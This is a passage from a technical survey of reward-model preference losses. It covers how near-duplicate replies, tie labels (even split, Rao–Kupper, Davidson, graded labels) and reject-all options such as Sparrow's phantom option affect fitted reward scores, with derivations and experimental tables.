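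Their example asks for descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. The simulated raters come in three groups. In the largest, with 40% of raters, people prefer romance to art and art to food. Another 30% prefer food, then romance, then art, and the last 30% prefer art, then food, then romance. If everyone votes by topic, romance beats art 70% of the time, art beats food 70% of the time, and food beats romance 60% of the time. Adding descriptions that focus on restaurants, which appeal to the same people as food, gives these average win rates:

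| Topic | Three topics | Restaurants added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romance | 55% | 50% |
| Art | 50% | 57% |
| Food | 45% | 47% |
| Restaurants | – | 47% |

Art overtakes romance although nobody's opinion has changed. The same thing happened when Procaccia and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 comparisons of each kind, with GPT-4o mini both writing the descriptions and acting as the raters. They correct for this by weighting each reply by the share of the space of possible replies that is closer to it than to any other, so near-copies split one weight. With these weights, the scores of the three topics hardly changed. The researchers caution that they instructed the model to write about separate topics, and that nobody knows how common near-copies are in practice.

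### Whether a fixed prompt makes the assumption safe

Rho and Lee, who use a softmax with an option to reject every candidate, call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) "a tolerable approximation" for a fixed prompt and say that correlated alternatives would need a richer model. They also note that candidates are typically independent samples from one policy. If so, a candidate's position in the set doesn't indicate whether it is nearly identical to another.

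The best evidence for this defence comes from a test with AI judges. Bakshi and colleagues had eight language models answer 200 prompts and asked four AI judges to pick the best of two or three answers. They compared sets containing two related models, such as two versions of Llama, and a third, unrelated model with sets in which another unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the pair. If related answers were perfect substitutes and all the answers were equally good, the odds of a judge picking the third model over the related model that stayed in both sets would be twice as high when the pair was present, a shift of 0.69 in the log-odds. The measured shift was 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). Comparing choices within the same prompt reduced it to 0.03, with an interval that included zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear shift of 0.12. Part of the apparent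 failure of IIA therefore seems to come from mixing prompts on which related models do well or badly together.

Bakshi and colleagues also fitted a *nested* model, where a parameter $\lambda$ runs from 1 for independent noise to 0 for identical candidates. The estimates for sets of three lay between 0.81 and 0.94, except for one above 1. The scores in the Oppenheimer experiment would reverse only if $\lambda$ were below about 0.23.

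But answers from two versions of Llama can differ a great deal, while two samples from one policy may differ by a word. Each judge was also a single model, so the within-prompt test could not detect disagreement between groups of people. The human evidence is more limited. In 1.8 million votes from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, people's preferences between versions of the same model were stronger than Bradley–Terry scores implied, with log-odds about 1.37 times as large. Shared noise would have this effect, since it cancels when a rater compares two similar answers. However, these votes were used to score whole models across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one reply to one prompt. For people's choices between two summaries from the same policy, the multiplier was 1.17 in the full data but 1.02 in the training portion alone, and the researchers judged the test inconclusive.

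Independent sampling offers less protection than the defence implies, because it makes the wording of the replies independent but not raters' reactions to them. If a policy gives essentially the same answer 80% of the time, 97% of its sets of four contain at least two copies of that answer, and 41% have exactly the three-to-one split that Xu and colleagues built by hand. Such sets are likely when the question is short and factual, or when reinforcement learning has led the policy to repeat its highest-scoring answer.

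Copies distort the scores most when raters fall into groups that disagree. If a set contains $k$ interchangeable copies of one reply, the split vote lowers that reply's fitted score by at most $\log k$ relative to a different reply, or 1.10 for three copies. If 95% of raters prefer the copied reply in a pairwise comparison, its lead is 2.94, so it still scores higher with three copies. If 60% prefer it, its lead is only 0.41, and two copies are enough to reverse the order. This can happen with open-ended prompts about style, politics or level of detail when the policy repeatedly generates replies that take the same approach.

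A developer can check whether near-copies violate the independence assumption by showing some raters a pair of replies and others the same pair plus a near-copy of one of them. If the odds between the original two replies stay the same, the softmax is adequate for that kind of set. If the near-copy takes votes mainly from the reply it duplicates, removing near-copies before raters see the set is simpler than fitting a correlated model.

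## Ties and "no preference" labels

A rater who sees two nearly identical replies may want to say that neither is better. Raters who have this option use it often. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of the human annotations it took from MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between language-model replies, were ties. It left the ties out of both training and testing.

Trainers commonly handle ties in one of four ways. They can drop them, train the reward model towards an even split, use a formula that gives ties their own probability, or collect graded labels such as "slightly better", with "about equal" in the middle. The choice usually has little effect on which of two replies scores higher, but it has a large effect on the gap between their scores.

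### Counting a tie as half a win for each reply

Christiano and colleagues used an even split for their video clips in 2017. Chatbot Arena also counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). If $d = r_A - r_B$ is the gap between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$L = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d).$$

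The derivative of the tie loss with respect to the score gap $d$ is $\sigma(d) - \tfrac12$. It is positive when A is ahead, negative when B is ahead and zero when the scores are equal, so training on a tie pulls unequal scores together. If A scores 1 and B scores 0.5, the derivative is 0.12. Labeling B the winner would move the gap in the same direction, with a derivative of 0.62.

*EditReward* (2025) describes a closely related method for training a reward model for edited images. If raters call two images equal overall but each is better on one of two criteria, the pair appears in the training data twice, once with each image as the winner. The two Bradley–Terry losses add up to twice the even-split loss.

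### Formulas with a probability for ties

An even split changes the training target, but the Bradley–Terry model still doesn't assign a probability to ties. Statisticians developed two formulas that do, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to language models.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published theirs in 1967. They assumed that a judge cannot notice very small differences. The rater perceives the gap $d$ plus some noise, and declares a tie if the result is smaller than a threshold $\alpha$ in either direction. With the logistic noise of the Bradley–Terry model, this gives

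$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d-\alpha) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The tie parameter $\theta = e^{\alpha}$ is at least 1, and at 1 the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Two equally good replies tie with probability $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$.

Roger Davidson's formula of 1970 makes the weight of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the weights of the two wins:

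$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{Z}, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\, e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the three numerators. The parameter $\nu$ is zero or more, and equals the odds that two equally good replies tie. The formula is a softmax over three options, in which the score of the tie is the average of the two replies' scores plus a constant.

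Chen and colleagues set $\theta = 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that equally good replies tie half the time. For replies with scores of 1 and 0.5, the predictions are:

| Outcome | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A wins | 62% | 35% | 32% |
| Tie | – | 48% | 49% |
| B wins | 38% | 17% | 19% |

The two tie models look almost the same here, but they give different splits among raters who pick a winner. Under Davidson's formula, 62% of those raters pick A, as in the Bradley–Terry model, because the odds of A winning over B winning are always $e^{d}$. Under Rao and Kupper's, 68% pick A, because only raters who noticed a large difference pick a winner. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains more generally that Davidson's model separates whether there is a winner from which reply wins,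 while Rao and Kupper's does not.

### How hard each label pulls

The Rao–Kupper probability of a tie can also take the form $(\theta^2-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$. The derivative of its negative log with respect to $d$ is

$$\sigma(\alpha+d) - \sigma(\alpha-d) = P(A \text{ wins}) - P(B \text{ wins}).$$

For Davidson's model, dividing the numerator and denominator of the tie probability by $e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}$ and taking the negative log gives a loss of $\log(e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu) - \log 2\nu$. Its derivative with respect to $d$ is half of $P(A \text{ wins}) - P(B \text{ wins})$. The derivative of the even-split loss has the same form, because $\sigma(d)-\tfrac12$ is half the difference between the two Bradley–Terry probabilities.

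As $\theta$ approaches 1, the Rao–Kupper win probabilities approach those of Bradley–Terry, and the pull of a tie approaches $\sigma(d)-\sigma(-d)$. This is twice the pull of the even split, because the Rao–Kupper loss contains both log terms at full weight, while the even split halves each of them. As $\nu$ approaches 0, the pull under Davidson's model approaches that of the even split.

This table gives the derivatives for the same two replies. A positive number means that training narrows A's lead.

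| Label | Bradley–Terry with even split | Rao–Kupper, θ near 1 | Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A wins | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.65 | −0.44 |
| Tie | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.19 | +0.06 |
| B wins | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.83 | +0.56 |

With a larger $\theta$, a tie does less to shrink the reward gap between two replies, because the model makes ties more likely even when the replies differ somewhat. A win does more to widen the gap, because it is now evidence of a difference big enough to notice.

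### When dropping ties exaggerates differences

Suppose raters really do follow one of the two tie models, and a trainer fits Bradley–Terry scores to their labels. With unlimited data, the fitted gaps would be:

| How raters behave | True gap | Fitted gap, ties dropped | Fitted gap, even split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | 2.0 | 2.80 | 1.61 |
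| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

If raters behave as Davidson assumed, dropping ties leaves fewer labels but doesn't distort the reward gaps. If they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, it widens every gap. Dropping ties then multiplies small gaps by $1+T$, where $T$ is the probability that two equally good replies tie, so it can at most double them. Large gaps grow by at most $\log\theta$, which is 1.10 in this example.

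None of this changes which reply scores higher, so best-of-N would return the same one. If tie rates are similar across prompts, the wider gaps also do little harm in reinforcement learning, since a larger penalty $\beta$ largely offsets them. They are more harmful when tie rates vary. If 100 raters compare two replies, and 90 call it a tie, nine pick A and one picks B, dropping the ties leaves a 90% preference for A and a gap of 2.20, the same as if 90 of the 100 raters had picked A and ten had picked B. Splitting the ties evenly gives a gap of 0.16, the Rao–Kupper loss with $\theta = 3$ gives 0.17 and Davidson's with $\nu = 1$ gives 0.32.

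If a network never trains on pairs of similar quality, nothing in its training keeps their scores close. Chen and colleagues showed this with machine translation. For each Chinese sentence, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 English translations, and an automatic quality metric scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The researchers trained policies with DPO and measured the gaps between scores on new sentences.

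| Training | Average gap, clear pairs | Spread of gaps, tied pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Clear and tied pairs, ordinary DPO | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Clear and tied pairs, Rao–Kupper | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Clear and tied pairs, Davidson | 4.6 | 2.0 |

A policy trained only on clear pairs typically put tied translations further apart than the average clear pair, and which translation it favored was close to random. Both tie models reduced the standard deviation of the gaps between tied translations to less than half the average clear gap. Ordinary DPO did not, because it treated the translation with the marginally higher metric score as a full winner.

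Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse, which supports the usual practice of discarding close pairs. With the tie models, the best translations were about as good as those from training on clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to its starting point. Leaving out ties therefore reduced translation quality little, if at all, even though it badly distorted the gaps. The experiment on summaries gave a similar result.

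In slides for the 2025 conference version, Chen reports better results than ordinary DPO on mathematics problems. For these problems, two solutions count as tied if the model that wrote them solved the problem correctly in all eight attempts. This definition doesn't require anyone to judge quality, but it considers only correctness, so one tied solution could still be much clearer than the other.

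### The bias from forcing a choice

Many datasets contain no ties because the interface had no button for them. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what this does to the scores. They assume that raters follow the Rao–Kupper model, and that a rater who has to choose between tied replies picks at random. The share of raters choosing A is then $P(A \text{ wins}) + \tfrac12 P(\text{tie})$, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of

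$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}.$$

The added term always has the opposite sign to $d$, so every gap shrinks, by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.51 when $\theta = 3$. At that $\theta$, a gap of 0.5 becomes 0.38, the same as when ties are split evenly. Forcing a choice therefore biases the gaps in the opposite direction from dropping ties.

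The result depends heavily on the assumption that raters pick at random. In Rao and Kupper's account, the rater perceives a difference that is too faint to report. If the rater follows this faint impression when forced to choose, A wins whenever $d$ plus the noise is above zero. This happens with probability $\sigma(d)$, so the Bradley–Terry fit has no bias. Real raters probably fall between guessing and following a weak impression.

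Liu, Ge and Zhu also propose a correction for existing datasets. At each training step, it takes the network's current gap as $\hat d$, solves the equation for $d$ and puts that larger value into the Bradley–Terry loss. This appears to be backwards, because the loss pushes the larger value towards the shrunken gap in the labels, so the network's own gap ends up even smaller. In the example, the true gap is 0.5, the labels imply 0.38, and the network's gap would settle at 0.28. To undo the bias, the trainer would have to shrink the network's gap before putting it into the loss.

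The correction improved results in the reported tests. A 160-million-parameter DPO model predicted 60% of held-out preferences with $\theta = 5$, compared with 53% without the correction. A 2.8-billion-parameter version won 56% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO according to one AI judge and 54% according to another. But a perfect fit would rank every pair the same way with or without the correction, so the higher accuracy must come from how the correction affects the course of training. It may act as regularisation, since the loss levels off while the network's gaps are still small.

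They then tested the Rao–Kupper loss itself. In a simulation with known rewards, it estimated the gaps between rewards more accurately than Bradley–Terry, by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. To test it on real text, the researchers used two large language models to identify ties in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. One found 847 and the other 3,553. Because ties were so rare, the researchers trained on smaller sets with varying shares of ties. The loss's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties and was clear when every pair was a tie.

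That last case is weak evidence for the tie formula. DPO starts with every score at zero, where a tie has no gradient, so a policy trained only on ties should not change. If it beats ordinary DPO, that then shows only that the starting model was better than one trained on nearly random labels. Liu, Ge and Zhu say the main limitation of their work is that it has no ties labelled by people.

### Graded labels

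An even split gives A a target of 0.5. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend the idea to any number of grades. Each label becomes a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same", and the loss is

$$L = -Z\log\sigma(d) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(-d).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(d) - Z$. The method's one condition, called "wisdom of the crowd", is that for any pair of replies, the average of $Z$ over raters must equal the share of the population that prefers A. To help meet this condition, the paper suggests telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that reply.

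Under this condition, labels with two, three or five grades all lead to the same expected loss, because the loss is linear in $Z$, but their noise differs. If 80% of raters prefer A, two-way labels are 1 for those raters and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 0.16. With a "same" option, 60% could answer 1 and 40% could answer 0.5, which keeps the average at 0.8 but lowers the variance to 0.06. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that a finer scale of this kind never increases the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise, and expect it to usually help when data is limited.

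This seems to contradict the paper on forced choices, where the same even split makes gaps too small. The two papers describe the same effect on the model but differ on what the model should learn. If the score should predict how people vote when they must choose, and they guess when they see a tie, the even split is correct. If the score should measure the difference raters perceive, the even split understates it.

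The experiments used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to generate labels that met the condition by design. Finer labels raised scores on RewardBench, a separate test set of preference pairs. A one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 76.7% with two grades, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 82.4% with two grades and 85.8% with either three or five. On new pairs from the training dataset, the gains were under half a percentage point.

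Another experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. The loss in the table compares each model's predictions with the exact probabilities from the large reward model. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69.

| Ties in training data | Llama accuracy | Llama loss | Gemma accuracy | Gemma loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 76.6% | 1.04 | 83.2% | 6.48 |
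| 25% | 76.7% | 0.33 | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 0.42 | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% | 0.69 |

Accuracy barely changed until ties made up all the data, but the predicted probabilities changed far more. Without ties, both models ranked replies well but were so overconfident that always predicting 50% would have given a lower loss. For Llama, the loss rose again as ties became more common, as one would expect when even-split targets pull scores together.

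Liu, Pan and colleagues object to the Rao–Kupper model because it needs an extra parameter, and would need more for every added grade of preference. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, address this objection by learning those parameters from the data. They divide the range of possible reward gaps with thresholds. The probability of a label is the probability that the reward gap plus logistic noise falls between that label's two thresholds. With two thresholds, at $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, this is the Rao–Kupper model.

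In one study, reward models were trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, where people compared replies on a seven-point scale. Learned thresholds were compared with three simpler ways of using the grades: requiring a wider gap for stronger preferences, giving stronger preferences more weight, and setting soft targets by hand. Across three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks, learned thresholds that were symmetric around zero had the best average in seven of 12 settings. Their mean score over all 12 was 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for weighting, 69.1% for wider gaps and 66.8% for soft targets.

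The weak result for soft targets came from the same loss as Liu, Pan and colleagues used, but with human labels. It suggests that it is hard to guess target values that match the population's preferences, as their theory requires. It does not refute the theory, because nobody had checked whether the hand-set values matched. Learned thresholds avoid this problem, and moving the labels by one grade left their results almost unchanged.

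Afsharrad and colleagues also report that wrong predictions had an average gap of 0.50, compared with 3.83 for ordinary Bradley–Terry. Some of this reduction may come from a narrower scale, because their method penalises large thresholds. The main results don't isolate the effect of ties, and the middle grade covers both "about equal" and "unsure".

### Tests with ties that people declared

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of human ties. Professional raters compared 182,000 pairs of generated videos on three qualities and could mark a tie on each. Liu and colleagues then trained one reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and another with the Rao–Kupper loss, fixing $\theta$ at 5. The table gives each model's accuracy on a new set of human comparisons, first on pairs with a winner and then on all pairs. For the second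 figure, each model predicts a tie when the gap between the two videos' scores is below the cut-off that makes that model most accurate.

| Quality | Winners only, Bradley–Terry | Winners only, Rao–Kupper | All pairs, Bradley–Terry | All pairs, Rao–Kupper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 72.6% | 73.4% | 61.2% | 61.5% |
| Visual quality | 77.1% | 76.3% | 52.3% | 60.5% |
| Motion | 73.5% | 72.4% | 59.4% | 64.6% |
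| Match to the prompt | 71.6% | 72.1% | 53.1% | 53.6% |

Training on ties made almost no difference to picking winners. It helped substantially in recognising ties in visual quality and motion, but not in the other two rows. For motion, the Bradley–Terry model did hardly better than random scores. Random scores reached 59.1%, presumably because ties were so common that calling nearly everything a tie worked well.

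These results with human labels confirm the synthetic tests' suggestion that the ranking stays similar but a small gap becomes a more reliable sign of a tie. They do not show that the Rao–Kupper loss is the best way to achieve this, because the experiment did not compare it with an even split.

Fixing $\theta$ at 5 implies that equally good videos tie 67% of the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026), also on video, uses the same value, but text replies may need a different one. Under the Rao–Kupper model, ties are most common between equally good replies, so the 26% tie rate in MultiPref implies only that $\theta$ is at least 1.7. A trainer with labelled ties can estimate $\theta$ from them instead of using a value from another paper.

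*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how ties affect a policy. Raters marked single videos as "pass" or "fail", and the researchers paired the videos, treating a pass as better than a fail and two passes as a tie with an even split. Adding the ties raised the reward model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.3%. After reinforcement learning, however, a benchmark score for realistic human figures rose from 0.843 to 0.900 with ties and to 0.869 without them.

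The proposed explanation is that ordinary pairs don't limit how much scores can differ among passing videos. The reward model can give a few of them very high scores for some superficial feature, which the policy then learns to produce. Ties keep the passing videos' scores close together. This benefit is plausible, and a ranking test would miss it. However, the raters never declared these ties, and two passing videos can differ in quality.

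Lian and colleagues did not pair two failures as a tie, because one failed video can be much worse than another.

### Ties among more than two replies

With several replies, the even split becomes a uniform target over the tied ones. If $m$ replies tie for best, the loss is the average of $-\log p_i$ over them, where $p_i$ is the softmax probability of reply $i$. The gradient of the loss with respect to a reply's score is $p_i - 1/m$ if the reply is tied for best and $p_i$ otherwise.

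The four replies about the blue sky have scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. If the rater calls A and B equally good and better than the rest, the gradients are −0.03, −0.21, +0.17 and +0.06. B's score rises much more than A's, which narrows the gap between them, and the other two scores fall. If all four tie, the gradients are +0.22, +0.04, −0.08 and −0.19, and all the scores move towards their average.

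The threshold idea of Rao and Kupper also extends neatly to a single pick. Suppose a rater names a best reply only if its appeal exceeds every other by at least $\alpha$. With Gumbel noise, the highest appeal among the rivals again has a Gumbel distribution, so

$$P(i \text{ is clearly best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+\theta\sum_{j\neq i}e^{r_j}}.$$

The remaining probability goes to the label "no clear best". With $\theta = 3$, the four sky replies are clearly best 23%, 12%, 7% and 2% of the time, which leaves 56% for that label. The label doesn't show which replies were close.

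For full rankings with ties, Davidson's approach is more convenient. At each step of the Plackett–Luce model, the rater may pick a group of tied replies instead of a single reply. A group's weight is the exponential of its average score, multiplied by a constant that depends on its size. This covers every pattern of ties, but the number of possible groups grows from 15 with four replies to 511 with nine.

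Tie constants estimated from pairs also cannot be reused for larger sets. With $\nu = 1$, A and B tie 49% of the time when the rater sees only those two. If the rater sees all four replies and can pick one or a tied pair, the same constant gives a tie for first place 72% of the time. A trainer therefore has to estimate the constant separately for each set size.

Splitting a ranking into pairs avoids these complications, because each tied pair can use any of the two-reply losses. InstructGPT's developers dropped their tied pairs, but they could have kept them with an even split or a Rao–Kupper term, without changing how the rest of the ranking entered the loss.

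## When every candidate is bad: adding an option to reject them all

A rater can call two equally bad replies a tie, but a tie doesn't record the more important fact that neither is fit to send. Some interfaces have a separate button for this. Chatbot Arena added one labelled "both are bad" in April 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu report in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) that voters pressed it in 17% of the next 1.8 million blind votes, almost as often as they declared a tie.

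When a rater rejects every candidate, a trainer can discard the label, count it as a tie, or treat rejection as one more option with its own score. Only the last approach gives the reward model's scores a zero point.

### Sparrow's phantom option

DeepMind used a version of this idea for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web and show its evidence (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Raters picked the best of two to five possible replies. They could also mark all of them as bad, and in some rounds they could declare a tie. DeepMind built Sparrow's preference model from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, by training only the last 16 of its 80 layers.

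The loss for one comparison, after restoring a minus sign that the printed formula lacks, is

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{class}} - (1-\alpha)\log\frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}} + \beta\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2.$$

The first term trains the network to predict whether raters found a reply plausible and supported by its evidence. The second is the softmax choice loss for the chosen reply $b$. The third is meant to keep the average score near zero, and is smallest when the scores in the comparison add up to zero. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms.

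The training data came from 73,273 comparisons. Of these, 32,405 had four options, and 23,412 were two-way comparisons taken from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system for answering questions. The team paired each winner with every reply it had beaten, so one pick among four gave three pairs. They then added a *distractor* to each pair, a reply chosen at random from elsewhere in the data. Candidates for the same prompt are usually all on topic, so comparing them does little to teach a reward model that an off-topic reply is bad. Adding distractors teaches it this without extra work from raters.

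The distractor also complicates the meaning of zero, because the printed sum includes its score along with those of the real replies. If the distractor scores −4, the two real replies have to average +2 for the total to be zero. A typical real reply would then score well above zero, the supposed average.

When raters marked everything as bad, the trainer added a "phantom" option with a score of 0 and treated it as the rater's pick. The choice loss becomes

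$$-\log\frac{e^0}{e^0+\sum_i e^{r_i}} = \log\Big(1+\sum_i e^{r_i}\Big),$$

which falls as the replies' scores become more negative. For ties, the target was a uniform distribution over the options.

Glaese and colleagues write that the evidence term and the all-bad labels improved preference modelling, but they give no figures for either. Their ablations, which remove parts of the system to see what each contributes, cover evidence, reranking, the rewards for following rules and the adversarial conversations used in training. None of them tests the phantom option on its own, so Sparrow's good results are not evidence that the option helped.

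The finished system didn't use zero as a cut-off either. For reinforcement learning, it subtracted a running average from the scores and divided by their standard deviation. For best-of-N, it converted each score to $\sigma(r-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average score on validation data, and multiplied the result by a measure of how well the reply followed Sparrow's rules. The level of the scores affects that product. If two replies score 3 and 4 points below average, the better one's converted score is 2.6 times as large, but if they score 3 and 4 points above average, it is only 3% larger, and the choice between them depends almost entirely on the rules. By lowering scores on prompts where every reply was bad, the phantom option could therefore have changed which reply Sparrow sent, though nobody reports testing this.

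### Datasets and leaderboards that drop the signal

Nvidia collected similar labels two years later but discarded them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) gave raters two replies and six graded preferences, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for replies so bad that "trying to identify a winner is pointless". The interface had no option for equally good replies because the team wanted raters to look harder at small differences instead of avoiding a choice.

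Three to five people labelled each pair. The team stored "Neither response is valid" as −100 and excluded those labels. Fewer than 10% of pairs had under three usable labels, but that figure also includes pairs that raters skipped because they could not judge them. The published figures therefore don't show how often people thought both responses were invalid. After the team also removed pairs on which raters disagreed too much or had no preference on average, 7,118 pairs remained.

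The same raters had graded each reply separately on a five-point scale, so HelpSteer2 still contains information about absolute quality. A reward model trained only to predict the helpfulness grade scored 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.7% for the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch. Starting Bradley–Terry training from the grade-predicting model raised the Bradley–Terry result to 93.7%. But the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, so this second stage can shift them off the original five-point scale.

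The grades also show why an all-bad label shouldn't count as a tie. When two replies had the same helpfulness grade, raters still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Two replies that deserve the lowest grade can presumably differ in quality too.

Leaderboards built from public votes handle the "both are bad" label inconsistently. *RSI Arena* (2026), which fits its ratings the way Arena's own leaderboard does, counts it as half a win for each side. Chen and colleagues do the same when they rate models. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts ties as half a win each but excludes the both-bad votes. Either treatment is reasonable for a leaderboard, which only needs to rank models, but a reward model would not learn from either whether a reply is good enough.

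### Rejection as a choice

Rho and Lee explain rejection in the same way as any other pick. Rejecting everything, the *outside option*, has an appeal with its own Gumbel noise, just as each candidate does. Its fixed part is $C(x)$, the standard that raters apply to prompt $x$. If $\tilde r_i$ is the fixed part of candidate $i$'s appeal, the probability of picking that candidate is again a softmax:

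$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\tilde r_i}}{e^{C(x)}+\sum_j e^{\tilde r_j}}.$$

Now divide the top and bottom by $e^{C(x)}$ and write $r_i$ for $\tilde r_i - C(x)$, the candidate's lead over the standard. This gives

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{r_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, since the outside option now has a score of zero. This term appears in every comparison, whether or not the rater rejects the candidates. Training minimises the negative log probability of the rater's decision.

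Dividing the first probability by the second leaves $e^{r_i}$, so

$$r_i = \log\frac{P(i)}{P(\text{reject all})}.$$

A reply's score is the log of the odds that a rater picks it over rejecting every candidate. These odds are observable, so the data now determine the zero point.

The four replies about the blue sky have scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. With the outside option included, raters pick A 40% of the time, B 24%, C 15% and D 5%, and reject all four 15% of the time. C and rejection are equally likely because both score zero. Adding 2 to every reply's score would lower the rejection rate to 2%, and subtracting 2 would raise it to 56%, but neither change would affect how often raters prefer one reply to another in ordinary comparisons.

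If a rater sees only one reply, the formula reduces to $P(\text{accept}) = \sigma(r)$. Half of raters would accept a reply that scores 0, 73% would accept one that scores 1, and 90% would accept one that scores 2.2. Rho and Lee call a reply acceptable when its score is above zero, which is a lenient standard because nearly half of raters may still reject it.

The zero point can also differ between prompts. People expect more precision from a factual answer than from a poem, so $C(x)$ is higher for the factual question. The model learns only the difference between a response's quality and $C(x)$, not $C(x)$ itself. If a poem and an answer about drug doses both score 0.5, the same share of raters would accept each, although the answer about doses may be far more careful. A prompt typically appears only once in the training data, so the network has to infer how strict raters will be from the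 prompt's wording and what it has learned from other prompts.

The method needs examples of both rejection and acceptance. If raters never reject anything, the loss keeps falling as all the scores rise together, and a score of zero has no useful meaning. Rho and Lee suggest that a plain Bradley–Terry model may be enough in that case. If raters reject nearly everything, they recommend improving the policy before collecting more labels.

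Their own test used simulated raters. A 270-million-parameter Gemma model wrote two continuations for each of 12,000 film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was, from −1 to 1. The researchers added Gumbel noise to both scores and to an outside option at 0, then recorded the option with the highest result as the rater's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices and later used it to withhold weak best-of-N answers.

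The simulated raters follow the outside-option formula by construction, so the experiment can't show that people do. The standard was also the same for every prompt, so the experiment doesn't test the more difficult case, where the standard varies by prompt. With scores confined to this range, the simulated raters pick one of two worst possible continuations 42% of the time instead of rejecting both. Human raters would probably reject two plainly unacceptable replies more consistently.

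### Why the option has to be present every time

Rho and Lee's loss includes the outside option in every comparison. According to Sparrow's appendix, the trainer adds the phantom option when raters mark all the replies as bad. The two methods treat a rejection the same way but differ when a rater picks one of the replies. The table shows the gradients for the four sky replies, where a negative number means that training raises the score.

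| Label | A | B | C | D | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater picks A, outside option always present | −0.60 | +0.24 | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| Rater picks A, phantom added only for rejections | −0.53 | +0.29 | +0.17 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Rater rejects all, either method | +0.40 | +0.24 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.85 |

When the outside option is always present, each pick pushes the combined scores up by 0.15, the predicted probability of rejection, and each rejection pushes them down by 0.85. If raters reject this set 15% of the time, the pushes cancel and the scores stay where they are. If they reject it less often, the scores rise.

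With the phantom option, picks never change the overall level of the scores, and rejections always lower it. The choice loss alone therefore has no finite solution. The phantom appears only when it is the right answer, so favouring it more strongly always lowers the loss. The loss keeps falling as every score goes to minus infinity.

Sparrow's centring term stops the scores from sliding, but it also determines where they settle. Suppose raters reject a set of four equally good replies 15% of the time. In the outside-option model, each reply should score 0.35. Under Sparrow's loss without the evidence term and the distractor, each would score −0.04 with $\beta = 0.1$ and −1.83 with $\beta = 0.001$. The labels are the same in both cases, so a score's distance from zero reflects the trainer's choice of $\beta$ more than what raters would accept.

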